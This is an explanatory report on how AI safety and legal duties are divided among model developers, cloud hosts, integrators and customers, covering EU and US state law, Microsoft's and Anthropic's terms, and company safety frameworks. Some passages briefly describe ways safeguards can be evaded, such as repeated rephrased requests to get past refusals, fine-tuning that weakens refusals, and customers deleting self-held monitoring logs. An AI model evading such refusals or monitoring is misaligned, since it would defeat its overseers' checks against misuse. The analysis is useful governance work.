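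The new rule on sexual images divides responsibility for a safeguard more clearly than most of the Act does. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material.

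The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. In a typical chain, the developer would do the first two and an integrator could do the last two. The integrator is responsible for the whole product because it is the system's provider, even if the weak point is in the developer's training. A deployer that uses the product lawfully is not at fault for the provider's missing safeguards.

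### Models that firms develop together or for each other

When several firms have contributed to a model, the European Commission looks at which of them places it on the market. If a bank has a laboratory train a general-purpose model and then markets the model under its own name, the bank is the provider. The bank will need the laboratory's training records to meet its duties, so it should arrange access to them before the work begins.

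A consortium is harder to classify. The provider is usually the coordinator but, depending on the case, may be the consortium itself. Members that want to know in advance who will report an incident therefore have to agree on that themselves.

Which firm has the duties can also depend on geography. Suppose a laboratory supplies a model to a software firm, both outside the EU, and the software firm sells a product containing the model in Germany. The Commission treats the laboratory as the model's provider in the EU, even if the laboratory never dealt with a European customer. But if the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including the use of its model in products intended for that market, the software firm becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own product.

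The exclusion protects the laboratory if the software firm ignores its wishes, but it leaves the software firm with duties it cannot meet alone. The firm would have to describe training data it has never seen and, for a frontier model, also assess systemic risks and secure weights that it may not hold. In practice, it would have to get the laboratory's help or stay out of the EU.

### The one-third rule

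A downstream firm does not usually become the provider of a model by fine-tuning it. The Commission considers the firm a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

If a laboratory used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model, the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, so a firm that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model further does not become the provider.

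If the firm does not know how much computing power the laboratory used and cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same firm, doing the same work on the same model, exceeds this threshold and becomes a provider. For other general-purpose models, the fallback is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold in FLOP | Status after using 10²⁵ FLOP |
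|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | Not a provider |
| It took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Provider |
| It has systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Provider |

In this example, the threshold is 30 times lower because the laboratory has not disclosed its compute figure. The AI Office can obtain the figure under Article 53, but the Commission's list of information for downstream firms does not include it. A firm that plans a large modification should therefore ask for the figure in its contract, since a good estimate or a number from the laboratory may spare it a provider's duties.

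The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power. With a fixed threshold, a firm could become a provider merely because it worked on a large model. The Commission's earlier draft set fixed thresholds of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10²⁴ for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under that draft, the firm that used 10²⁵ FLOP would have become a provider even if it knew the original model's figure.

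The draft also had a test for modifications that took a model's total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second firm adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so under the draft the second firm would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Under the final one-third rule, the threshold is about 2.7 × 10²⁴, and the second firm's addition is just below it. The modified model has passed the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but under the indicator neither firm takes on the duties that come with it. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third figure is only a guide.

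Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than these thresholds. A common estimate for training is 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) per token (a fragment of text). If the software firm trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of clinical notes, it uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than even the lower threshold for models with systemic risk. The Commission expects few firms to qualify at present.

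A firm that does qualify must document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm must also meet the duties for such models and notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the developer should consider smaller, foreseeable modifications in its own risk assessment, although the guidelines do not specify to what extent.

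It may also be unclear who made the modification. Often a customer sends training data through an online service and never receives the model's weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and treats control over the weights as an important factor. If the original provider keeps that control, it may legally count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data.

### State laws in the United States

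California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The person must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Some of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

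Before a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. Frontier developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but must notify an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An allergy missing from one patient's summary would not meet that definition.

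In California, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A hospital that uses a model internally is therefore not deploying it, whereas in the EU the hospital is the deployer. A cloud host does make the model available to others, but the duties apply to frontier developers, so a company that only hosts models has none. The law is less clear about a cloud company that also trains frontier models. The reporting rule is not expressly limited to a company's own models, so it could be read to require such a company to publish a report when it offers another laboratory's new model.

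Integrators and buyers generally have no duties under SB 53 either. The hospital's staff could report a critical safety incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but the law doesn't require them to.

A firm that modifies a model can cross California's compute threshold but not the EU's, or the reverse. Suppose a firm uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model that originally took 9 × 10²⁶ to train. This is below the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute, or 3 × 10²⁶, but enough on its own to make the firm a frontier developer in California. A firm that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model whose original training compute is unknown may become a provider in the EU, but it uses too little to be covered by California's law.

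The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It counted using a frontier model as deploying it, and it transferred a large developer's duties to a buyer that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a model. The transfer rule would have covered the sale of a whole model but not an ordinary subscription. Lawmakers later replaced the text with one modelled on California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like California's law, it focuses on the firms that train frontier models, so a software firm that fine-tunes one for hospitals has few duties under either.

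### Whether to regulate downstream firms

Rules for a model's original developer may achieve little if a later modification can undo the developer's safety work. This point, made by Williams and colleagues, is a strong reason to regulate firms that modify models.

Williams and colleagues also give reasons for caution about regulating downstream developers directly. These developers are numerous and varied, and many are small, so direct rules could be expensive for them and difficult for a regulator to enforce. A modifier may also know little about the original model. They therefore give a central role to rules that make the original developer guard against risky modifications. For example, a laboratory that offers fine-tuning as a service could screen the training data and test the result before a customer can use it, and a single laboratory can do this for thousands of customers.

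This works much less well when the laboratory publishes the weights, because it can then neither see nor stop modifications. Before release, it can still fine-tune the model to test how easily the safeguards fail, and withhold the weights if they fail too easily. But it cannot test every future modification. For severe risks, there is therefore still a case for placing direct duties on the firms that make dangerous changes, even if most downstream firms remain exempt.

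Laufer and colleagues found that regulating the integrator alone can backfire, which is a further reason not to do it. Their finding is not an argument against giving duties to both the developer and the integrator, as the EU will once its high-risk rules apply.

CERRE describes real AI value chains as often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. Rules based on those roles may therefore treat the same work differently depending on how companies have organised it. The Act already does this with fine-tuning. When a laboratory fine-tunes its own frontier model, the new version remains part of a model whose systemic risks the laboratory must assess continuously. An independent software firm that makes an identical change below the one-third threshold has no duty to assess systemic risk, even though the patients' exposure to harm is the same.

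A law that was neutral between these arrangements would place the duty on whoever changes the model. Anyone who weakened a model's refusals, for instance, would have to test the result, whether or not they had trained the original. But a small firm may weaken refusals without noticing, so it would have to run the test to find out whether the law required one. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a firm can usually calculate how much compute it will use before it starts. This is why the Commission prefers a criterion that is simple to check.

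A better rule might combine both approaches. A regulator could require a short, standard safety test after any fine-tuning and impose a provider's full duties only on firms whose models fail it or whose modifications are very large. The laboratory could supply the test, which would give small firms the expertise they lack. This would cost more than the current exemption, and a standard test would miss some dangers, but it would catch modifications that use too little compute to fall under the one-third rule.

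The Commission could move some way in this direction without a new law. Under its guidelines, the criterion is a significant change in risk, and the one-third figure is an indicator. However, the Commission tells firms in its answers to common questions that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed that figure. A software firm could reasonably rely on that answer and skip a test that the broader criterion might require.

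## What contracts and product terms fix in advance

Even when a law gives a firm a duty, it often leaves the details to a contract, and most customers negotiate very little of it. They accept a cloud company's standard terms, and an administrator then picks from a list of settings. Those terms and settings determine which company handles the customer's data, which one screens the model's answers and who pays for certain losses. They cover data protection in great detail but barely cover harm that the model itself causes.

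### How Claude came under Microsoft's terms

In September 2025, Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. An administrator who switched Claude on also accepted Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement, according to a Microsoft notice that PUPUWEB (2025) reposted. The customer then had a contract with Microsoft for the assistant and another with Anthropic for one of the models inside it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) left open how many of Microsoft's document controls would work on text that a third party processed.

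On 7 January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customer data under the main contractor's terms. According to Microsoft, its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum now govern the use of Claude in Copilot. A hospital that uses Claude in Copilot no longer has a separate contract with Anthropic for that use. If Anthropic mishandles one of the hospital's documents, the hospital can hold Microsoft to those terms and leave Microsoft to deal with Anthropic.

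Microsoft also extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to Claude in Copilot, promising to protect customers against copyright claims over what the assistant writes.

Oversight moved to Microsoft as well. A supplier must pass a security and privacy assessment before it becomes a subprocessor, and Microsoft continues to check it afterwards. The supplier may use customer data only to provide the service Microsoft hired it for. Customers can read the list of subprocessors and subscribe to notices of changes, but they rely on Microsoft to do the checking. This is probably an improvement for a small clinic, which could not have assessed Anthropic on its own.

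### Defaults by region and product

In January, Microsoft turned Claude on for most commercial customers but left it off in the EU, the United Kingdom and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within Europe. European customers who had accepted Anthropic's terms the year before had to opt in again. Government customers could not get Claude because it lacked the necessary US security certification.

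A separate setting covers Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft turned it on by default for European accounts created after 25 March 2026, even though the processing took place outside the EU Data Boundary. A European hospital that opened its account in April could have the general Anthropic setting off and this one on. Microsoft describes the two settings as separate but also warns that customers lose access to Anthropic's models unless they enable Anthropic as a subprocessor, and these statements are hard to reconcile. An administrator who wants to keep Claude out has to check both settings.

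Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, announced on 5 November that organisations across Europe would get Claude within the boundary. *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reports that Microsoft will turn the models on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled them. Until then, Claude stays off if a European administrator ignores the setting. After that date, a hospital whose administrator ignores it will have a new model that it may never have tested.

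Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, reports that customers who switch Claude off lose two features, Copilot Cowork and AI in SharePoint, which run on Claude by default and don't let users choose another model. In other features, it is not always clear which model is running. Copilot's Researcher tool can write a report with one company's model and then improve it with another's. If the finished report contains a dangerous error, the customer may not know which company's model introduced it.

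### When a setting changes the contract

Claude Fable 5 is also available in Copilot, but under different terms. Because Anthropic retains the model's prompts and answers, Microsoft classes Fable 5 as a preview model with data retention. For such models, Microsoft treats Anthropic as an independent processor, so Anthropic's commercial terms and data protection addendum apply and Anthropic controls how it stores the data. Microsoft keeps these models off until an administrator turns them on, even in regions where other Claude models are on by default.

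The doctor sees both models in the same Microsoft product, but for the hospital's lawyers, choosing Fable 5 largely restores the arrangement of September 2025. It is less clear whether Microsoft's copyright commitment applies to the retained-data models. Microsoft exempts them from its Product Terms and data addendum but doesn't mention the copyright commitment, so on a literal reading the commitment still covers them. A customer that depends on it would be safer with written confirmation from Microsoft.

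Adding a tool can also change which terms apply. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* give the Data Protection Addendum priority over other licence terms, but list exceptions by product. A developer at a software firm could add web search to the firm's model through Microsoft's Bing tools in Foundry in an afternoon, without asking the firm's lawyers. The addendum does not apply to the model's Bing searches, which send customer data outside the region and the compliance controls the customer had chosen.

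Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians, has an exception closer to the clinical example. By using it, a customer instructs Microsoft and its subprocessors to train AI models on customer data. That data may include patients' health information, and people may review it. Under the terms, a customer that does not want to give this instruction can only stop using the product. These terms settle who may use the records before anyone signs in, but a hospital that assumed the general rule applied could easily miss them.

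### Harm the Copilot terms leave out

Suppose a doctor asks Copilot to turn a patient's record into a discharge letter, and Claude leaves out a penicillin allergy. The patient may die as a result, even though the subprocessor arrangement has worked as intended. The copyright promise is irrelevant here, and Anthropic has used the data only to provide the service, with none of it stolen.

Microsoft's published description of the subprocessor arrangement does not specify who tests a new Claude version inside Copilot, who watches for misuse, whether Microsoft must tell Anthropic about a dangerous answer, or how soon a fault in the model must be corrected. The companies may have settled all of this in their private contract, but customers have not seen it, so they cannot plan around its terms.

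Microsoft is testing Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as another option in Copilot, and some evidence suggests that Microsoft keeps control of its instructions. Endicott, in *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*, reports that subprocessors' models work under Microsoft's system prompts and guardrails. He mentions this to explain why Grok will keep a professional tone, so we learn little from it about which harmful answers the guardrails would stop.

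### The same models through three clouds

A software firm building its own product normally buys model access through a cloud service. Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI (which Anthropic now lists as Google Cloud Agent Platform) all offer Claude, but the companies' roles differ.

Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic both sells and operates Claude on Foundry. Customers accept Anthropic's terms, and Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor and the company that promises a level of service. Microsoft provides the connection, login and billing. In documentation from before the general launch, Microsoft referred customers to Anthropic for questions about screening for harmful content.

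That makes Claude on Foundry quite different from Claude in Copilot, although both involve the same two companies. It also affects where European customers can use Claude. In July, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) found no European data zone for Claude, and in late November Anthropic still listed only global and US options. So a European software firm may be able to use Claude inside the EU boundary when its staff write letters in Copilot, but not when it builds a product on Foundry.

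A customer can run Opus 5.5 on either Microsoft's or Anthropic's machines, but Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's. A firm that chose Azure hosting for confidentiality and then upgrades to Fable must send its prompts to Anthropic's infrastructure. If its Azure subscription forbids data retention, the firm must also open a separate subscription, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

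InfoQ quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that on Bedrock and Vertex AI the model runs in the customer's own part of the cloud. Anthropic's retention policy still applies there to Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic states that the retained text stays within Amazon's or Google's cloud. Amazon's launch post for Fable 5, quoted by TomAnthony in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, contradicts this by stating that the data leave Amazon's data and security boundary once the customer opts in. The two companies may mean different things by "the data", or one of the pages may be out of date. A software firm should ask Amazon which it is before it promises a hospital anything about where its data go.

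Microsoft itself runs, filters and monitors OpenAI's models on Foundry, and passes none of the text to OpenAI. This arrangement is almost the opposite of Claude's. Microsoft's reviewers may read passages that its systems flag, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, those reviewers are located there.

For some other models, the customer has to do much of this work. In Microsoft's model-specific terms, Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, requires customers on Foundry to filter unlawful content or review it before distribution, and to monitor their users for abuse. The customer still owes these duties to Black Forest Labs if Microsoft approves a request to switch off one of Microsoft's filters.

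| Arrangement | Developer | Cloud company | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models in Copilot | Processes data as Microsoft's subprocessor | Contracts with the customer, vets Anthropic, sets system prompts | Turns Claude on or off |
| Claude Fable 5 in Copilot | Sets the data terms and stores prompts and answers | Provides the product and keeps the model off by default | Opts in and accepts Anthropic's terms |
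| Claude on Foundry | Contracts with the customer, runs the model, screens text and reviews flagged content | Provides the connection, access controls and billing | Chooses the model and hosting |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Receives no prompts or answers | Contracts with the customer, runs the model, filters and monitors | Sets filter thresholds |
| Black Forest Labs' models on Foundry | Can enforce its own terms and demand that a user lose access | Sells and hosts the model | Filters or reviews output, monitors users and removes offenders |
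| Claude Fable models on Bedrock or Google Cloud | Requires retention and applies its safety classifiers | Stores the retained text, on Anthropic's account | Turns retention on |

The last row comes from Anthropic's rules for its most capable models. For other Claude models on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company's terms determine who monitors what.

### What happens when a customer relaxes the logging

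Some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets past the model's refusals. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping text from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, which lets its systems compare requests.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary option for customers with confidential data, which lets eligible customers use Fable models with no data retention for their own internal business applications. Programs called safety classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but by Anthropic's own reasoning, they will miss some attacks that unfold over many requests. Certain products built on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic, so an integrator can pass a relaxed safeguard on to its own customers.

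The permanent replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their encryption keys, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. Eight members of a financial industry group helped define what a large bank would need, including who may look at the data and when. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, automated monitoring can then run without human review by Anthropic.

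Letting customers store their own logs suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker could then delete or hide the logs. The scheme will need some way to prevent this. Someone must also judge whether an alarm is false, and if Anthropic's staff do not, the customer needs people who can.

Microsoft has a comparable exemption for the models it sells directly. An approved customer can have Microsoft stop storing text for abuse monitoring and stop human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. The customer can confirm in its Azure account that storage is off. A hospital that buys the finished product from a software firm cannot see that firm's account, so it has to ask the firm.

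Integrators can obtain such exemptions too. GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers, says that it has a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic and that Google does not log GitHub's prompts for abuse monitoring. This leaves GitHub in the best position to notice a user who is slowly assembling an attack, but its statement is about privacy and does not require it to look for such users.

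### Clauses that pass duties down the chain

Developers usually start with a usage policy, a list of things customers may not do with the model, but they often have no contract with the customer. Microsoft's terms for Grok make xAI a third-party beneficiary, so xAI can enforce its policy directly against a customer that signed only with Microsoft. Meta and Black Forest Labs have the same right for their models. The clause does not give the customer a matching right to make the developer fix a fault.

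A usage policy prohibits misuse of a model but does little about failures in ordinary use. If a summariser omits a patient's allergy, for example, nobody has broken the policy. Policies can also be too broad to guide anyone. Meta's terms for Llama forbid using the model to help plan activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. Read literally, this could cover a tool for planning surgery, though Meta presumably did not intend that.

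Black Forest Labs goes further and requires an integrator to bind its users to equally protective terms. The integrator must cut off a user immediately if it learns of a breach, or if Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects one. This makes even a small software firm responsible for policing people it may barely know.

Audit rights let one firm check whether another keeps its promises. Like contractual penalties, they work better for things that leave a record than for the effort behind a safety test. They also may not extend to other companies' systems. Microsoft, for example, excludes other cloud providers' computers from its audit commitments for one of its data-scanning products.

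A contract can forbid useful checks. Mistral, a French developer, bars customers on Foundry from bypassing its moderation and from any "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. Mistral probably wrote the clause to stop hackers, but a software firm does something very similar when it tries to provoke dangerous answers before selling to hospitals. The firm would be wise to get Mistral's written permission first. Otherwise the contract may deter the only firm able to test the finished product.

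### Clauses for when something goes wrong

Data protection terms commonly require a company to tell its customer about a data breach. Anthropic, for example, promises breach notification under its agreements for the text it retains from Fable and Mythos. A harmful answer may involve no breach, so to cover it the firms would have to define what counts as a safety incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name someone to receive the report. Notice should go both ways, because the hospital may find a fault first, while the laboratory may learn from another customer that the fault is widespread.

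Even a good notice clause depends on a doctor recognising the incident. If everyone on the ward assumes that the original note was wrong, the notice period does not start.

A right to suspend the service is quicker, since a firm that controls the model can use that right without going to court. Microsoft can throttle or suspend an account, and Anthropic can withdraw its no-retention option in response to misuse. However, the right does not oblige the firm to suspend service, and the firm may lose revenue if it does. Suspension can also cause harm when a hospital relies on the product. A contract can reduce that danger by requiring a fallback, such as an older version or a manual procedure, and by having the hospital practise switching to it.

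Indemnities decide who pays when a third party sues. On Foundry they differ a good deal by model:

| Developer | What the customer must cover | What the developer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | Any third-party claim related to the customer's use or distribution of the model | No indemnity in the model-specific terms |
| Black Forest Labs | Claims over outputs, fine-tuning, users' conduct and other matters | No indemnity in the model-specific terms |
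| Mistral | Claims from use that violates the terms | Claims that its products infringe intellectual property |

Mistral's protection does not cover a claim to the extent that a modification by anyone other than Mistral caused it. A software firm that fine-tunes a Mistral model can therefore lose part of its protection, even if the change is far below the EU's one-third threshold for becoming a model provider. Black Forest Labs adds a release in which the customer gives up its own claims against the company over outputs and content filtering, including claims the customer does not yet know about.

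None of these indemnities covers a hospital when a model gives bad medical advice. The customers' indemnities protect the developer, while Mistral's indemnity and Microsoft's copyright commitment for Copilot cover only intellectual property. Other contracts may offer more protection, especially to large buyers who can negotiate, but a small firm on standard terms will probably have to carry this risk or insure against it.

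A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from another, often to the fees paid over some period. Suppose a software firm pays a laboratory $100,000 a year under a contract that caps the laboratory's liability at one year's fees. A patient wins $2 million from the two firms under joint and several liability and collects all of it from the software firm. If a court holds the firms equally to blame, the software firm could normally recover $1 million from the laboratory. But if the cap applies to that claim, the software firm recovers only $100,000 and bears the remaining $1.9 million.

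The cap does not reduce the patient's $2 million claim, because the patient never signed the contract. It limits what the laboratory pays in this case to 5 per cent of the loss, which also reduces the laboratory's financial incentive to prevent another loss.

An indemnity can also fail to protect the developer. If the software firm had promised to cover all the laboratory's losses and the patient collected from the laboratory instead, the software firm would owe the full $2 million. With assets of only $500,000, it could pay a quarter of that, and the laboratory would lose the remaining $1.5 million. A developer that relies on indemnities from small customers may therefore recover less than it is owed. Requiring those customers to carry insurance would help if an insurer is willing to cover the risk.

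### Apple and Google

Apple and Google have disclosed much less about their agreement. In a joint statement in January 2026, they announced a multi-year collaboration to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new models would support Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, including a new version of Siri. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests that a device cannot handle alone.

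The statement puts Apple in control of the finished service but does not explain how Apple's models are made from Gemini. Google might give Apple weights to train further, or adapt the models itself to Apple's specifications. Apple might also train smaller models on Gemini's answers. If Apple holds the weights, it has to guard them and can change what the model refuses to do. If Google adapts the models, it can more easily fix a fault in the training. Unless outsiders know how the models are made, they cannot tell which company the EU would treat as the provider.

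The companies have not published the contract, and their statement did not assign any safety duties, such as testing the models after adaptation or telling the other company about a dangerous failure. It also did not specify whether Google could make Apple withdraw a model, or mention indemnities. Although the product is on many phones, the public knows less about these points than a small firm can learn about an image generator on Foundry.

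Monitoring is the hardest of these duties to assign. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that even its own staff cannot read users' requests. If that also holds for the Gemini-based models, and Google has no access either, neither company can search stored conversations for patterns of misuse as Anthropic does with Fable. They would have to rely more on testing before release and on safeguards that run during each request.

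## Company safety frameworks and shared-responsibility guides

Frontier developers also write their own rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, agreed in May 2024 to publish such rules, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing research group METR, counts twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It describes these policies as protocols for how companies evaluate "their models" for severe risks and reduce those risks. When a company sells or builds on a model that another firm trained, it is unclear whether that model counts as the company's own.

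Cloud companies and industry groups also publish shared-responsibility guides that list the safety tasks customers are responsible for. Neither these guides nor a company's safety framework binds another firm unless a contract includes its terms.

### How Microsoft screens frontier models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, tracks five dangerous abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; escape from human control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft starts with benchmarks of general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, because it treats progress in these as an early sign of the dangerous abilities. If a model scores high enough on these benchmarks, testers examine it more closely. They may fine-tune it or connect it to tools to find out the most it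 can do.

The testers then rate each ability as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model rates high if it gives a fairly unskilled attacker meaningful help with a highly destructive cyberattack. Microsoft releases such a model only if safeguards bring the rating down to medium or low, and it promises to pause development and deployment if they cannot. Microsoft has not yet set rating levels for loss of control and manipulation.

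Two rules determine which models Microsoft screens. The first covers any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", such as those of the EU, California and New York. The second covers any model, its own or another firm's, that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The EU's guidelines use the same fraction to determine when a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider.

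If Microsoft offers Claude on Azure without changing it, a literal reading of the first rule requires Microsoft to screen it, because frontier laws apply to Claude. But those laws place their duties on Anthropic, and much of the framework makes sense only for models that Microsoft trains. Microsoft refers to its own "most advanced" models and schedules the first benchmarks during pre-training, when a host would not normally have access. An appendix describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

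The narrower reading also fits Microsoft's statement in its model catalogue that it has not evaluated Anthropic's models against its own standards. That reading is therefore probably right, but Microsoft has not ruled out the broader one.

Light fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it can weaken a model's refusals while using far less computing power than the threshold. Microsoft promises a new in-depth assessment after significant fine-tuning, or when it opens a model to fine-tuning, but only for models that have already had one.

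| What happens to the model | Does the framework require Microsoft to screen it? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft trains a model that a frontier law covers | Yes |
| Microsoft fine-tunes another firm's model with more than a third of the original compute | Yes |
| Microsoft fine-tunes another firm's frontier model more lightly | Unclear, but the tuning itself does not trigger screening |
| Microsoft hosts another firm's frontier model unchanged | Unclear, probably not |
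| A customer fine-tunes a model on Microsoft's platform | Not under the fine-tuning rule |

A second screening by the host would cost money and repeat some of the laboratory's work. It would also give the host, which can refuse to sell the model, its own evidence about the danger. Microsoft has a broader AI governance programme for less extreme risks, which applies to the systems it develops and deploys. Copilot is one of these, so Claude should get some review when used there. It is less clear how much of the programme applies when Microsoft only lists Claude in a catalogue for software firms to build on.

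The difference affects what information an integrator receives. For models that go through the full process, Microsoft promises documentation with a summary of the evaluation results, the safeguards it applied and the risks integrators still need to test for. The evaluation results go beyond the information the European Commission lists for downstream firms. A software firm that picks another company's model may have to get equivalent information from the laboratory.

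### What other companies promise about partners

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, comes closest to addressing partners directly. Under the policy, a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. In this review, the officer could object to a hosting deal that removed an important safeguard. However, the policy does not list the clauses such a contract must contain, so much depends on the officer's judgement.

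For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers that block dangerous requests, along with access controls and continual testing for ways around them. The plan makes no exception for models that customers reach through a cloud company, so a strict reading would require these protections on every host. But Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, so a partner could receive a less restricted model without breaching the policy.

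In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise covers Anthropic's own decisions, so to cut off a particular host or customer, it would have to rely on its contracts and its control of the service. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53, so the scaling policy does not cover all of its legal commitments.

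OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's own models. It calls for a new assessment if a change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, makes the earlier assessment unreliable. OpenAI therefore has to consider what integrators might do with such access before granting it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also applies to Google's own models. It would cover a Gemini model before Google passed it to Apple, but it does not settle who tests the version Apple puts on its phones.

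Amazon's February 2025 framework applies to frontier models that Amazon develops, so it doesn't cover Claude, which Amazon sells through Bedrock. The 2025 versions of these three frameworks set no general rule that every host must run the same safeguards.

Amazon accepts some responsibility as a host. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote when Claude Fable 5 was about to return to Bedrock, claims that the company considers its duties to both customers and "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases a model. It also claims strong protection for model weights on Bedrock. Its general statement of concern for society does not set a test that Claude must pass before Amazon sells it, or a danger level at which Amazon would refuse to sell it.

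Anthropic's new misuse monitoring is the clearest example of the same safeguard on several hosts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the company worked on the monitoring with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It will run on all three companies' clouds, and Help Net Security reports that customers will get equivalent controls whether they buy from Anthropic or from a cloud partner. A software firm will therefore not be able to avoid the monitoring by changing hosts. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

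Uniform safeguards can also prevent some customers from using a model. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that healthcare providers were among those that could not adopt Anthropic's most capable models under its earlier data retention rule, because storing confidential data conflicted with privacy rules. The new scheme removes that obstacle but leaves any human review of alarms to the customer's own staff, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. A software firm with twelve employees probably has no one suited to do that review, though a large hospital group may.

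### Dividing duties by layer

Microsoft's guidance for customers divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters its inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to a user interface and to other data, and the usage layer covers what people do with the finished product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although Microsoft may offer the customer some controls.

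The division depends on what the customer buys. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* explains that for a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for the model, the application and their safety systems. The customer trains its staff, has people review the output and works out how laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, apply. A customer that builds on Azure takes over responsibility for the application, including its prompts and safety systems. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they leave the customer with the least to do.

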